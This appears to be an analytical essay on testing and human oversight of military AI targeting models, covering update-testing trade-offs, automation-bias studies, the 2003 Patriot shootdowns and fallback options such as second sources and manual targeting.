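A calculation shows where each side's argument applies. Suppose developers send out an update every six weeks. A model with a good update finds 85% of targets, but one update in ten has a defect that cuts this to 20%. If the force fields each update at once, it doesn't notice a defect until the next update. If it tests each update for a week first, it catches every defect, and when it finds one it keeps the old model for the rest of the cycle.

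| Old model's recall in current conditions | Average recall if the force fields the update at once | Average recall if it tests for a week first |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
| 80% | 78.5% | 83.8% |

Waiting for a test does more harm than good if the old model is already failing, but testing first is better if it still works. Choosing therefore requires knowing how well the fielded model performs now. The calculation counts only missed targets. If the defect makes the model mark friendly vehicles as enemy ones, a gain of a few points of recall cannot justify skipping the test.

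A short test can block updates with severe defects within hours, while slower tests continue after fielding. Suppose testers show an updated model ten known targets and reject it if it detects five or fewer. They would wrongly reject a model with 85% recall about 1% of the time, and would catch one with 20% recall more than 99% of the time. But they would catch a model with 75% recall only 8% of the time.

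The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprinted official release, describes a recent policy on counter-drone weapons that allows interim and time-bound approvals when tests support a finding of low or manageable risk. Legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days after lawyers receive the necessary information. The policy rules out repeating a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless "a material change creates a new risk". An enemy's new decoy changes none of these three, so officials could repeat the review only if they read "material change" to include changes in the enemy.

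Kane and Chaudhry suggest speeding up the security paperwork while keeping an independent test of whether the model does what its supplier claims. This is the best proposal in the dispute, because a network security review does not measure how well a model recognises tanks. But the proposal requires evaluators, and the department currently lacks them. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Congress ordered a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models. Congress also authorised a testing sandbox and an evaluation team, but Kane and Chaudhry write that neither existed by August 2026, although the deadlines had passed.

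### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

Until a retest is complete, the usual protection is a person who checks each recommendation. Kraus quotes an officer who told Manson how he agreed with an algorithm's conclusions in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This does not show that he was careless. If 95% of the detections were real, three in a row would all be correct 86% of the time, but at 60% that figure would fall to 22%. The danger is that he may keep accepting recommendations out of habit after the model's performance has changed.

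Time also limits human review. Kane and Chaudhry report that Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. But many people can work at once, and staff may have reviewed some of the targets before the war. If one analyst spent half an hour on each target, the review would take 500 hours, or about 42 analysts each working a 12-hour shift. The Maven programme now claims a capacity of 5,000 targets a day, which would need about 208 analysts at that rate.

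Kane and Chaudhry also cite a report by the Israeli magazine +972 on Lavender, a system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% of them, about 3,700 people, were flagged in error. Human reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision, which is enough time to confirm that a record looks complete but hardly enough to investigate whether it is true. The Israeli military disputes aspects of the report.

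Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed about 41% of the events, while students without an aid missed 3%. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, although accurate instruments contradicted it.

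Expertise reduces automation bias but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

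Neither experiment tested soldiers. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) used a task closer to military work, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to a new tool might therefore make users trust it too much.

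Human review also becomes less effective when a force needs it most. Suppose a reviewer accepts every real detection and rejects half of the false ones.

| Out of 100 detections | 90 are real | 30 are real |
|---|---|---|
| False detections the reviewer accepts | 5 | 35 |
| False share of accepted detections | 5% | 54% |

The reviewer is equally good in both columns. A review that was adequate in the tested theatre can therefore fail after a move, even if the reviewer is no more tired or rushed. A force can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding known errors to the model's recommendations during exercises. If staff reject 40 of 50, the review catches 80% of such errors, give or take 11 percentage points.

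Official promises to keep a person involved rarely specify what that person must be able to do. The Pentagon says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but its revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 envisions "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. An American official said the US and Chinese presidents agreed on human participation in military AI decisions, Sky News Arabia reports, but the agreement has no published text or means of checking compliance. The outlet adds that approval can become a formality when an officer lacks time or independent information.

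### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran in a largely automatic mode, and the army had trained their operators to trust the system. Patriot's software classified objects by fixed rules rather than with a model trained on examples, but in the Tornado case it showed the same weakness as a model used outside its tested conditions.

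The British inquiry found that the software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The classification rules were very broad because they were based on missiles available worldwide. The inquiry concluded that they should have been tighter and based on the known Iraqi threat. The Tornado's identification signal, which should have marked it as friendly, was probably not working, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had covered general threats but not how to recognise a false alarm.

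Patriot batteries also faced a much higher ratio of friendly aircraft to enemy missiles than they would in a heavy missile attack. The US Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks that Patriot engaged. If the system had mistaken 1 flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false targets alongside the nine real ones. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. But without an independent way to identify aircraft, operators might not have saved the Tornado even with another minute to study the same screen.

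### Narrower uses, second sources and manual methods

After an event that triggers retesting, a force can keep using a model if it limits the model to tasks where the old evidence still holds. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged, but he considers it effective for large offensives against targets in the open. All the Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times said an operator makes the final decision to strike.

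Major General Luke Cropsey, who manages the US Air Force's battle network, made a related argument in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. He said that when a tool has a narrow task, officers still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like and can check them. An officer can spot the mistake in a plan that sends an infrared-guided weapon into cloud. This check is less reliable when the enemy has changed its methods, because the officer's intuition may be as out of date as the model. An officer who expects tanks before an attack will not question a model that predicts a quiet week because no tanks have appeared.

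A second source of information can catch errors that the model and the officer share. JSP 936 recommends identifying alternative sources, and where they came from, whenever an AI system advises an operator. Origin matters because two sources may copy the same record, as a map and a target list could have done for the school in Minab. If two sources are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong 5.5% of the time, so the second source catches less than half of the first source's errors.

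The most cautious option is to switch the model off and return to manual methods. This might improve accuracy in recognising tanks in individual images, since soldiers did better than Maven at that task in the 18th Airborne Corps comparison. But people search far more slowly. CSET's study of the corps reports that about 20 people using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell of some 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. A unit with 20 trained analysts cannot add another 1,980 on the day a model fails, so it could search only the most important areas by hand. Its analysts would need regular practice without Maven to do that well.
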